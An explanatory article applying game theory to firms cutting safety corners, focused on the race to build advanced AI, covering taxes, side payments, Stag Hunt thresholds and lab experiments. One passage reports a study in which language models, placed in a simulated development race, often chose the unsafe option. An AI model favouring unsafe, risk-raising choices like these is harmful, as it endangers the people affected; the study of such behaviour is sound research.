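# Side payments and levies that sustain cooperation when defection is hard to observe

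## Why firms cut corners on safety when all would gain from restraint

Side payments and levies are transfers of money that change which action is most profitable for a firm. A side payment goes from one firm to another and depends on what somebody does or observes. A levy is a charge, compulsory or agreed, that firms pay to a government or a common fund. Economists study both as remedies for situations in which every firm in an industry would do better if all of them took care, yet each earns more by quietly taking less care. Pollution and overfishing are often problems of this kind. The remedies are hard to design because a firm seldom skimps on safety in full view, and a payment can depend only on something that somebody can see.

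Developers of the most capable AI systems now describe their position in much the same way. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted that no laboratory could slow down alone, given "intense competitive pressure". In September, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercially driven race to the bottom worsens the risks of AI, and called for slower gains in capability. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. But agreeing in public requires little of a company, and the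 financial pressure to compete remains. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and the leading laboratories have to outpace competitors to earn a profit on it.

### A game between two firms

In the simplest version of the problem, two identical firms, A and B, sell competing products. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between safe conduct (doing all the testing and taking all the precautions) and a shortcut (skipping some of them to sell sooner or cheaper). The table shows each firm's profit in, say, millions of dollars, after all costs, including the expected cost of accidents. Firm A's profit comes first in each cell.

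| | B: safe conduct | B: shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **A: safe conduct** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **A: shortcut** | 5, −1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. The "temptation" T, here 5, is what a firm gets from taking a shortcut while its rival is safe. The "reward" R, here 4, is what each firm gets when both are safe, and the "punishment" P, here 2, is what each gets when both take shortcuts. The "sucker's payoff" S, here −1, is what a firm gets from being safe while its rival takes a shortcut. A game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

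The numbers are invented, but there is a reason for their order. A firm that cuts its testing reaches the market first and takes customers from a careful rival that has also paid for precautions. If both cut testing, neither gets ahead and both face a higher risk of accidents. UChicago Harris' *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) summarizes recent work on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). It stresses that a catastrophe would hit every firm, whichever one caused it. Restraint by one firm then gives it little protection, which is one reason S is lower than P.

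If firm B is safe, firm A earns 4 by being safe too and 5 by taking a shortcut. The difference, T − R = 1, is the gain from defecting. If B takes a shortcut, A earns −1 by being safe and 2 by taking a shortcut too. The difference, P − S = 3, is the cost of cooperating alone. The shortcut is a dominant action, meaning that it is best for A whatever B does, so A does not need to predict B's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. B reasons in the same way, so both firms take shortcuts and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 4 each by being safe.

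Looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own, gives the same result. If both firms are safe, either can gain 1 by switching to shortcuts. If only one is safe, it can gain 3 by switching. If both take shortcuts, a firm that switches to safety drops from 2 to −1, so neither switches. Mutual shortcuts are therefore the only equilibrium. A promise to stay safe does not help by itself, because if one firm keeps it, the other still gets 5 by breaking it and only 4 by keeping it.

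In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times to see whether people would settle on the Nash equilibrium. They seem to have taken the result as evidence that an equilibrium need not be a natural solution. The game got its name from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker later told about two prisoners, each offered leniency for confessing.

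Some people cooperate even when defecting would earn them more. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which 1,993 students and online workers played for money, without repeated games against a known partner. The most robust finding was that cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, R − P. The loss from cooperating with a defector instead of also defecting, P − S, had no systematic effect. A larger gain from defecting against a cooperator, T − R, reduced cooperation only among participants who saw several games with different payoffs. The prediction that everyone cuts corners is therefore too strong for individuals in an experiment. It is probably closer to the truth for firms that answer to investors, but that is a judgement these experiments did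 not test.

A given industry may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. For AI, the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the label in its title. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the paper behind the university's summary, lends slight support to the same doubt. In its model, a firm that can credibly commit to slower, safer development induces its competitors to slow down too. In the table above, by contrast, B's best action is the shortcut whatever A has committed to. If restraint by one firm makes restraint more attractive to the other, the game may be a Stag Hunt, in which mutual safe conduct is also an equilibrium, and the remedy may be much cheaper.

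### The harm a firm leaves out of its sums

In the table, when A abandons safe conduct while B stays safe, A gains 1 and B loses 5. The two firms' combined profit falls from 8 to 4, but A weighs only its own gain. Economists call B's loss an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decider and that the decider neither pays for nor gets paid for. The idea is older than the word, which Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, traces to an article by Francis Bator in the late 1950s.

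Arthur Pigou had already worked out this idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He compared an investment's "private net product", which goes to the investor, with its "social net product", which includes the effects on everyone. Factory smoke dirties the neighbours' washing and damages buildings, but the factory owner is not charged for the harm. Rabbits from one landowner's game preserve spread into the next landowner's fields. In such cases the private product exceeds the social product, and investors put in too much. The social product can also be the larger one, as with a lighthouse whose owner cannot collect a toll from passing ships. Self-interest does not close either gap, so Pigou wanted the state to tax the first kind of activity and subsidise the second. In the running example, the state would tax shortcuts or subsidise safe conduct by enough to outweigh what a firm gains from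 a shortcut.

Ronald Coase thought this framing one-sided. In his 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost" (reprinted with replies to critics in Coase 1988, *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*), he argued that harm is reciprocal: stopping A from harming B harms A, so the sensible aim is to avoid the more serious harm. He then showed that the two parties might achieve this by themselves. In his example, a cattle-raiser's herd strays onto a farmer's unfenced land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops each year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays $3 in damages for keeping that steer. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 in both cases, so he keeps it only if it is worth more than that to him. The herd is therefore the same size under either rule, and the law affects only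 who pays whom.

Economists later named this result the Coase theorem. In the version Medema defends, rational parties who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient allocation of resources however the law first distributes the rights. The stronger claim, that they will reach the same allocation in every case, needs further conditions, including that the parties' wealth does not limit what they can offer. Coase did not believe that bargaining was costless in the real world. He used the assumption to show that Pigou's taxes were unnecessary in the frictionless world that economic theory then assumed, and he gave most of the article to what happens when bargaining is costly.

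Firms A and B have good reason to bargain, because together they earn 8 when both are safe and 4 in every other cell. Moving from mutual shortcuts to mutual safe conduct would therefore give them 4 more units to share. The table leaves out anyone else whom an accident would hurt. Customers and bystanders take no part in the bargain, so a deal that suits both firms may still leave the public with too much risk. A tax can, at least in principle, cover that harm.

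### Who has to see what

Each remedy depends on a different party being able to observe the right thing. A tax on shortcuts requires the government to tell which firm took one, and setting that tax at the exact optimum requires far more information. Coase argued that to set an ideal smoke tax, the authorities would have to learn what every affected neighbour would suffer under different patterns of smoke, what each could do to avoid it and at what cost, and the same for people who might move in. Most of the neighbours would not know, and those who did would have no incentive to say. He called such proposals "the stuff that dreams are made of". The objection is strong against a tax meant to hit the exact optimum, but it has less force where the aim is only to make two firms choose safe conduct. The government can then do without a full account of the harm, though it still needs a fair idea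 of what a shortcut is worth to a firm and must be able to catch the firm taking it.

Under a private bargain, the parties have to check compliance themselves. If B pays A to be safe, B has to know whether A was, and if A disputes it, a court or an arbitrator has to know as well. This requirement is easy to overlook in Coase's cattle example because it is so easily met. Anyone can count the steers and measure the trampled crop, and there is only one herd in the neighbourhood. Coase's list of the costs of market transactions includes the inspection needed to make sure that the parties keep to their terms. For safety work inside a competitor's laboratory, inspection may well cost more than all the other items.

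It helps to separate three levels of observability, since each calls for different payments.

In the best case, someone can reliably establish whether a firm acted safely or took a shortcut, so a tax or contract can depend directly on what the firm did.

An auditor's finding, an employee's complaint or a near miss points to a particular firm, but it is unreliable evidence that the firm cut corners. Some shortcuts produce no warning signs, and even careful firms sometimes have near misses or draw complaints. Fines based on such evidence will occasionally fall on firms that cut no corners.

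At the worst level of observability, only the joint outcome can be seen. If three ranchers keep cattle around the farmer's field and some get in at night, the farmer can see the damage in the morning but not whose cattle caused it. Pigou mentions a similar case in Britain. When a district had an exceptionally high rate of sickness, the National Insurance Act allowed the extra expense to be charged to employers, local authorities or water companies if their neglect was shown to be the cause. The sickness rate was a joint outcome, but proof of neglect made it possible to charge the body responsible. Without that proof, the only choices are to charge everyone or no one.

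For the most part, AI companies probably do less safety work than would be best. Mills reports that models now reveal less about how they reach their answers, and that companies' use of thousands of partly autonomous agents makes real-time auditing extremely difficult. Mills also reports that some people distrust the outside evaluators because of their ties to the industry. Amodei's plan, as Singh describes it, starts by giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. This is an attempt to get better evidence before any payments or levies depend on it.

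### Why a flat fee changes nothing

A payment changes a firm's choice only if it differs between the two actions. Suppose a firm must pay *a* if it is safe and *b* if it takes a shortcut. It then compares 4 − *a* with 5 − *b* if its rival is safe, and −1 − *a* with 2 − *b* if its rival takes a shortcut. The payments affect each comparison only through the difference *b* − *a*, so equal payments cancel, however large they are.

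A flat fee does not remove the incentive to take shortcuts, even if it is 10, more than either firm can earn. With that fee, each firm gets −6 if both are safe and −8 if both take shortcuts. If only one takes a shortcut, it gets −5 and its rival gets −11. A firm is therefore still better off taking the shortcut, by 1 if its rival is safe and by 3 if its rival takes one too. A flat subsidy fails for the same reason. Coase illustrated this with a strip of land along the cattle's route. If the cattle-raiser pays the farmer a fixed sum to leave the strip unplanted, whatever the size of the herd, the payment changes how much money each of them has but does not change the size of the herd.

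He added the condition that the payment must not be so high that it drives the cattle-raiser away. A flat fee can push a firm out of the market, but it cannot make the firm careful while it stays. Pigou cites the British petrol duty and the motor-car licence tax together, as charges on drivers that pay for the roads. Drivers pay more petrol duty with every mile, but the licence tax is the same however far they drive, so it affects whether they keep a car and hardly affects how much they use it. A flat fee can also fund inspectors, for example, but then any change in conduct comes from what happens to a firm when the inspectors find a problem.

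When evidence is poor, a fine can amount to a flat charge. Suppose a firm is fined whenever a warning sign appears. If the sign is just as likely after safe conduct as after a shortcut, the firm expects to pay the same amount whatever it does, so the fine deters nothing. Similarly, a charge on every firm after an accident deters a firm from taking a shortcut only to the extent that the shortcut makes the accident more likely.

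## Working out whether it is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt

The running example is a Prisoner's Dilemma because T exceeds R and P exceeds S. Each comparison can go either way, which gives four possible games.

| | P > S: a shortcut is the best reply to a shortcut | S > P: safe conduct is the best reply to a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **T > R: a shortcut is the best reply to safe conduct** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
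| **R > T: safe conduct is the best reply to safe conduct** | Stag Hunt | No dilemma |

Both names apply only when R exceeds P, meaning that the firms do better when both are safe than when both take shortcuts. If P exceeds R and the shortcut is dominant, game theorists call the game Deadlock. The firms then face no dilemma, because both take shortcuts and prefer that to both being safe. Their shortcuts may still be a serious problem for anyone an accident would hurt.

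In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A won't be careful even if it is certain that B will be. Promises and inspections therefore help only if they lead to consequences that change the payoffs, such as a tax that brings T (the payoff from defecting while the other cooperates) below R (the payoff from mutual cooperation).

The Stag Hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter wants to stay if he trusts the others to stay, and otherwise wants to leave. Two firms in this position have two equilibria, one in which both act safely and one in which both take shortcuts, and both firms prefer the first. Neither gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. Each needs assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other will be safe, and an inspector's report or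 a visible commitment may provide it without any payment.

Assurance can backfire in Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose that two simultaneous shortcuts would be ruinous, so that P is −3 instead of 2. If its rival takes a shortcut, a firm now loses 1 by being safe and 3 by taking one too. In each of the two equilibria in which firms choose without randomising, one firm is safe and the other takes the shortcut, and each firm would prefer to be the one taking it. If A convinces B that it will be safe whatever B does, B takes the shortcut. Removing the gain from defecting against a safe rival would be enough to sustain cooperation here, because a firm already prefers to be safe when its rival takes a shortcut.

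### How sure a firm must be of its rival

Suppose the two firms discover that accidents are more costly than they had thought. A firm that takes a shortcut alone raises the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, so T falls from 5 to 3. The other payoffs don't change. The game is now a Stag Hunt, because R exceeds T by 1 and P still exceeds S by 3.

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being safe. A then expects 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 from safe conduct and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2 from a shortcut. Safe conduct is at least as good when 5*p* − 1 ≥ *p* + 2, or *p* ≥ 3/4. A firm that is 70 per cent sure its rival will be safe still expects more from the shortcut (2.7) than from safe conduct (2.5).

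The general formula comes from weighing two possible mistakes. A firm that takes a shortcut against a safe rival forgoes R − T. A firm that is safe against a shortcut loses P − S. Safe conduct is worthwhile when *p*(R − T) ≥ (1 − *p*)(P − S), which gives the threshold

*p*\* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

With the new numbers, the threshold is 3/(1 + 3) = 3/4. A shared accident would probably also lower the careful rival's payoff, and both firms' payoffs when both take shortcuts. If it lowers S and P by 2 each, the threshold stays at 3/4 because P − S is still 3. Compensating a firm that is careful alone would lower the threshold. If the compensation raised S from −1 to 1, the loss from cooperating alone, P − S, would fall to 1 and the threshold to 1/2.

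John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), gave economists a way to compare the riskiness of two equilibria. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best when the rival is equally likely to take either action. Mutual safe conduct is therefore risk-dominant when *p*\* is below 1/2, or equivalently when R − T exceeds P − S. It is not risk-dominant in the example, where a firm facing such a rival expects 1.5 from safe conduct and 2.5 from a shortcut. Mutual safe conduct is still "payoff-dominant", because both firms earn more there. Harsanyi and Selten thought that rational players should choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium when the two criteria conflict, but people in laboratory experiments often have not done so.

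Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three Stag Hunts with the same threshold, 0.8, so that risk dominance favoured the worse equilibrium in each. The games differed in how much a player lost by choosing the wrong reply. When that loss was larger, players reacted more strongly to what earlier opponents did, and play settled on the worse equilibrium more often. This suggests that higher stakes may not help firms coordinate, because raising R − T and P − S in the same proportion leaves the threshold unchanged but gives a doubtful firm a stronger reason to protect itself.

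Larger groups find it harder to coordinate. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people choose an effort from 1 to 7. A player's earnings rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell, at a lower rate, with the player's own effort. Any common effort was an equilibrium, and everyone earned the most if all chose 7. Within ten rounds most players had dropped to 1. Pairs who stayed together over several rounds mostly climbed to 7.

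An industry resembles the larger groups if one careless firm can spoil the result for the rest. Suppose a firm in the modified example has four rivals, gets S if any of them takes a shortcut, and judges their choices to be independent. To be 75 per cent sure that all four will be safe, it has to be about 93 per cent sure of each. Later experiments on coordination have given mixed results, so risk dominance does not determine what a particular industry will do, but it does show where a statement of common interest alone is least likely to be enough.

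### The argument over AI development

We can't tell which game AI companies are in just from seeing them race, because mutual shortcuts are an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Deadlock. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) similarly argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer, however hard developers are racing. Whether the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt depends on what a developer would gain by speeding up if its rivals held back.

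*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries, each of which chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has only a chance *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

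Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) but reduces its payoff by *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the payoffs of a Stag Hunt. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 1/4, the gain is 2. With *c* = 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. With *c* = 3, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and *p*\* reduces to the gain divided by *c*, so each country holds back only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

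One accelerating country is enough to bring on the full cost *c*, and a second adds nothing to it. A country whose rival is already accelerating therefore can't reduce the danger by holding back, so it accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that a second country adds no cost among those that future work might change. If a second country added enough to the risk, S would exceed P and the game could become Chicken.

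*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the opposite headline conclusion from similar algebra. In its model, each of two sides chooses whether to build superintelligence at all. If neither builds, both get 0. If one side wins the race and keeps control of its AI, it gets W and the loser gets −W. The winner loses control with probability *q*, in which case both sides get the disastrous payoff −D. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

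A side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)W − *q*D, and it prefers a joint pause if this is below 0. The game therefore changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt when *q* rises above W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent, since a side that builds in secret and succeeds leaves the other no chance to retaliate. On these payoffs, the threshold reaches 50 per cent only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. The payoff from losing the race does not affect the threshold, because it matters only when the other side builds.

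The risk of disaster affects how much trust a pause requires. On the essay's payoffs, a side should pause only if it thinks the other will pause with probability of at least *p*\* = (1 − *q*)W/(*q*D), where *q* is the risk of disaster, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side facing an 11 per cent risk must be 90 per cent sure that the other will pause. At 15 per cent it must be 63 per cent sure, and a joint pause becomes risk-dominant only when the risk passes about 18 per cent. Even when a joint pause is an equilibrium, pausing can therefore be too risky for a developer who cannot observe what its rival is doing. According to the essay, the hard part of an agreement is verification and assurance, so much of Ash's worry about secrecy still applies.

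The two analyses disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the perceived danger is small compared with the prize, and a Stag Hunt when it is large. They differ in what they assume countries give up by showing restraint. Abraham and colleagues assume that somebody develops AGI in any case, so two restrained countries keep their even chances of the prize. The essay assumes that nobody gets the prize if both pause. It also relies on a high ratio of D to W. One reader objected that a person who expects AI to end ageing might see the prize as living more or less for ever. For such a person the ratio could be close to 1, and the crossing point close to 50 per cent.

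Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 per cent or more for an AI catastrophe, while Sam Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero". Those statements put some developers near the boundary between the two games and others on either side of it, depending on how they value winning, so neither label fits everyone in the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also starts from a single Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual sabotage prevails although cooperation would bring the most growth. That is a reasonable worst case to plan for, but the starting game is an assumption of the model, not evidence about the real one.

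### A race that both sides can watch

In each of these models, a player either chooses a pace once or compares fixed choices. Real developers can slow down, see what the others do, and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh modeled this situation in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), after Amodei's call to pace the frontier.

Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster, and the risk stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above it. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a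 lower rate β with its rival's. The firms care about the disaster only because it would end all their profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms develop at full speed for ever, with pacing, in which firms that are level at the threshold move forward with it. Under pacing, if one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader decides whether and when to wait. The result depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual pattern of risk.

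- **Low hazard, below (1 − *g*)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which firms respond only to the current state keeps two level firms pacing for ever.
- **Intermediate hazard, from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **High hazard, above (1 − *g*)α:** pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is how much faster each firm's profits grow if both race instead of pacing. When the hazard is below this limit, the extra growth is worth the danger to them. The upper limit, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth a firm loses by slowing down when its rival will race regardless, since it gives up its own progress while the rival's continues. It therefore takes a higher hazard to make a firm slow down alone.

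In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 1/2 and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level at the threshold each get 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. Both firms prefer pacing together, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, so this is again a Stag Hunt, played over time.

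In the low-hazard case, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the game between them is closer to Deadlock than to the Prisoner's Dilemma it is easily mistaken for. Neither would gain from an agreement to slow down, and only somebody who cares about the harm to others would want to impose one. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But if safety starts far behind, the leader may race on even under the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much growth by waiting for safety to catch up and would be exposed to danger in the meantime.

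All of this assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately, but AI companies use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability stays hidden and brings neither profit nor danger. This lets a firm race unnoticed for the length of the lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has built a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, which it keeps for as long as both race.

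If, with the same numbers, the hazard jumps to a constant 0.9 as soon as deployed capabilities pass the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula shows that the value of secretly breaking away rises with the lag, from 0.345 when there is almost no lag towards 0.417 when it is very long. At a lag of about 0.61 units of time, this value passes the 0.40 that a firm gets from pacing. Beyond that point, both firms still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each would gain by cheating, so secrecy alone has turned a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

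Firms cannot sustain joint pacing at any lag when the hazard is low, but they can at every lag when it is high enough. In between, a shorter lag widens the range of conditions in which firms can hold back without payments. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of placing an outside evaluator, such as the AI assessment organisation METR, inside a company to track its internal research. However, they assume that firms know how dangerous the race is. The two sides over AI disagree mostly about the hazard, and an evaluator who reveals a rival's capabilities does not settle that disagreement.

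### People and language models in an artificial race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simplified race for money. They recruited 471 participants online; 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis used data from 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100, which the two companies split if they tied.

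Unsafe choices also increased a company's own risk. A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of the company's choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum fixed at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

In a single round, a player earned 2.4 from Unsafe against Safe (T), 2 when both were Unsafe (P), 1 when both were Safe (R) and 0.6 from Safe against Unsafe (S). A single round was therefore a Deadlock, with mutual unsafe play earning twice as much as mutual safe play. Any dilemma came from the risk that accumulated over the race. The next table shows the total expected payoffs, over the expected nine rounds, for players who always make the same choice. The 30 per cent row shows where a Prisoner's Dilemma would have appeared, although the experiment had no such group.

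| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt |

The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma only for maximum risks between about 13 and 51 per cent. Between 51 and 92 per cent, always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe are both equilibria of this reduced game. The belief threshold falls from 68 per cent in the 60 per cent group to 3 per cent in the 90 per cent group, so a player at the highest risk should have needed hardly any trust in the other. Yet participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between these groups and a link with a separate measure of each person's taste for risk,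 but found neither. In the 10 per cent group, which they added later, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

Part of the explanation may be that players could react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han show that once players can use strategies that copy the opponent's last move, always playing Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. A player can choose Unsafe once, return to Safe and win by half a step at very little risk. Many participants may also have failed to work out how the risk would add up.

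The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent choosing Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, each additional step a player fell behind was associated with about 34 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, falling behind was instead associated with lower estimated odds of choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal. The setback also affected only the company that had taken the risks, so the experiment provides little evidence about accidents that hurt a careful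 rival.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same race, with widely different results. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 per cent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but its round-to-round patterns differed from people's.

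The models did not consistently reproduce the effect of falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33 per cent of decisions when it was last and 20 per cent when it was in the lead. The order reversed when prompts described the company's executive as more willing to take risks. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time regardless of its position. When Pham and colleagues raised the described willingness to take risks from lowest to highest, the share of Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

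They also tested whether a small model that was not one of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. A player that cannot work out those payoffs cannot tell a Stag Hunt from a Prisoner's Dilemma, so its choices are weak evidence about how a competent developer would respond to either.

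## Setting a tax or subsidy when conduct can be seen

If a government can reliably identify which firm took a shortcut, it can tax that firm an amount *t* each time. A shortcut then yields T − *t* against a safe rival and P − *t* against a rival that also takes one, while the payoffs from safe conduct, R and S, stay the same. A large enough tax turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game. The size required depends on T − R, the gain from taking a shortcut against a safe rival, and P − S, the loss from being the only safe firm.

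### How large the tax must be

A firm whose rival is safe prefers to be safe when R > T − *t*, so the tax must exceed T − R. Mutual safe conduct is then an equilibrium. A firm whose rival takes a shortcut prefers to be safe when S > P − *t*, so the tax must exceed P − S. If the tax exceeds both amounts, safe conduct is dominant.

In the running example the two amounts are 1 and 3.

| Tax | Shortcut against safe | Both safe | Both take shortcuts | Safe against shortcut | Game | How sure a firm must be that its rival is safe |
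|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1.5 | −1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | No level is enough |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | −1 | Stag Hunt | 75% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | −0.5 | −1 | Stag Hunt | 25% |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 4 | −1.5 | −1 | Safe conduct dominant | Any level is enough |

With a tax below 1, the firms take shortcuts as before and are simply poorer. Between 1 and 3, they are in a Stag Hunt. Subtracting the tax from T and P in the formula for how sure a firm must be of its rival gives (3 − *t*)/2. In general, for games in which P − S is larger than T − R, the threshold is

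*p*\* = (P − S − *t*) / [(P − S) − (T − R)].

The required confidence falls to one-half when the tax is midway between the two thresholds. In the example, mutual safe conduct is therefore risk-dominant when the tax exceeds 2.

Stopping firms from taking shortcuts may require a higher tax than keeping them from starting again. If both firms take shortcuts and expect each other to continue, even a tax of 2.9 changes nothing, because each firm gets −0.9 by carrying on and −1 by being safe alone. At 3.1, both switch to being safe. Once they expect each other to be safe, the government could cut the tax to 1.1 without giving either a reason to go back, but each firm would then have to be at least 95 per cent sure that the other would stay safe.

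People in laboratory experiments have cooperated more readily than this arithmetic suggests. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had 276 students play a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 60, R = 50, P = 40 and S = 10, in groups of four with changing partners. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to deduct 12 from anyone who defected against a cooperator. The deduction lowers T to 48, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. But it does not apply when both players defect, so a player expects to earn more by cooperating only if at least about 94 per cent sure that the partner will cooperate. No deduction of this kind, however large, could make cooperation dominant.

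A computer overrode some of the votes at random, so fines that a group had chosen could be compared with fines imposed on it. In the next round, 72 per cent of players cooperated under a chosen fine, 50 per cent under an imposed one, and 15 to 18 per cent with no fine. Groups that chose a fine contained more of its supporters, which explains only part of the gap between chosen and imposed fines. Among players who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated when the group's vote brought it in and 58 per cent when the computer did. About 42 per cent of those who had voted against it cooperated in either case. An industry may therefore cooperate more under a levy it has agreed to, mainly because of the firms that wanted the levy.

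A middling tax works differently when the gain from defecting is larger than the cost of cooperating alone. Suppose loyal customers protect a careful firm, so S is 1, and a firm that cuts corners alone captures a large new market, so T is 6. The gain from defecting is now 2 and the cost of cooperating alone is 1. With a tax of 1.5, a firm that cuts corners alone still gets 4.5, more than the 4 from mutual safe conduct. But a firm whose rival cuts corners gets 0.5 by doing the same and 1 by being safe.

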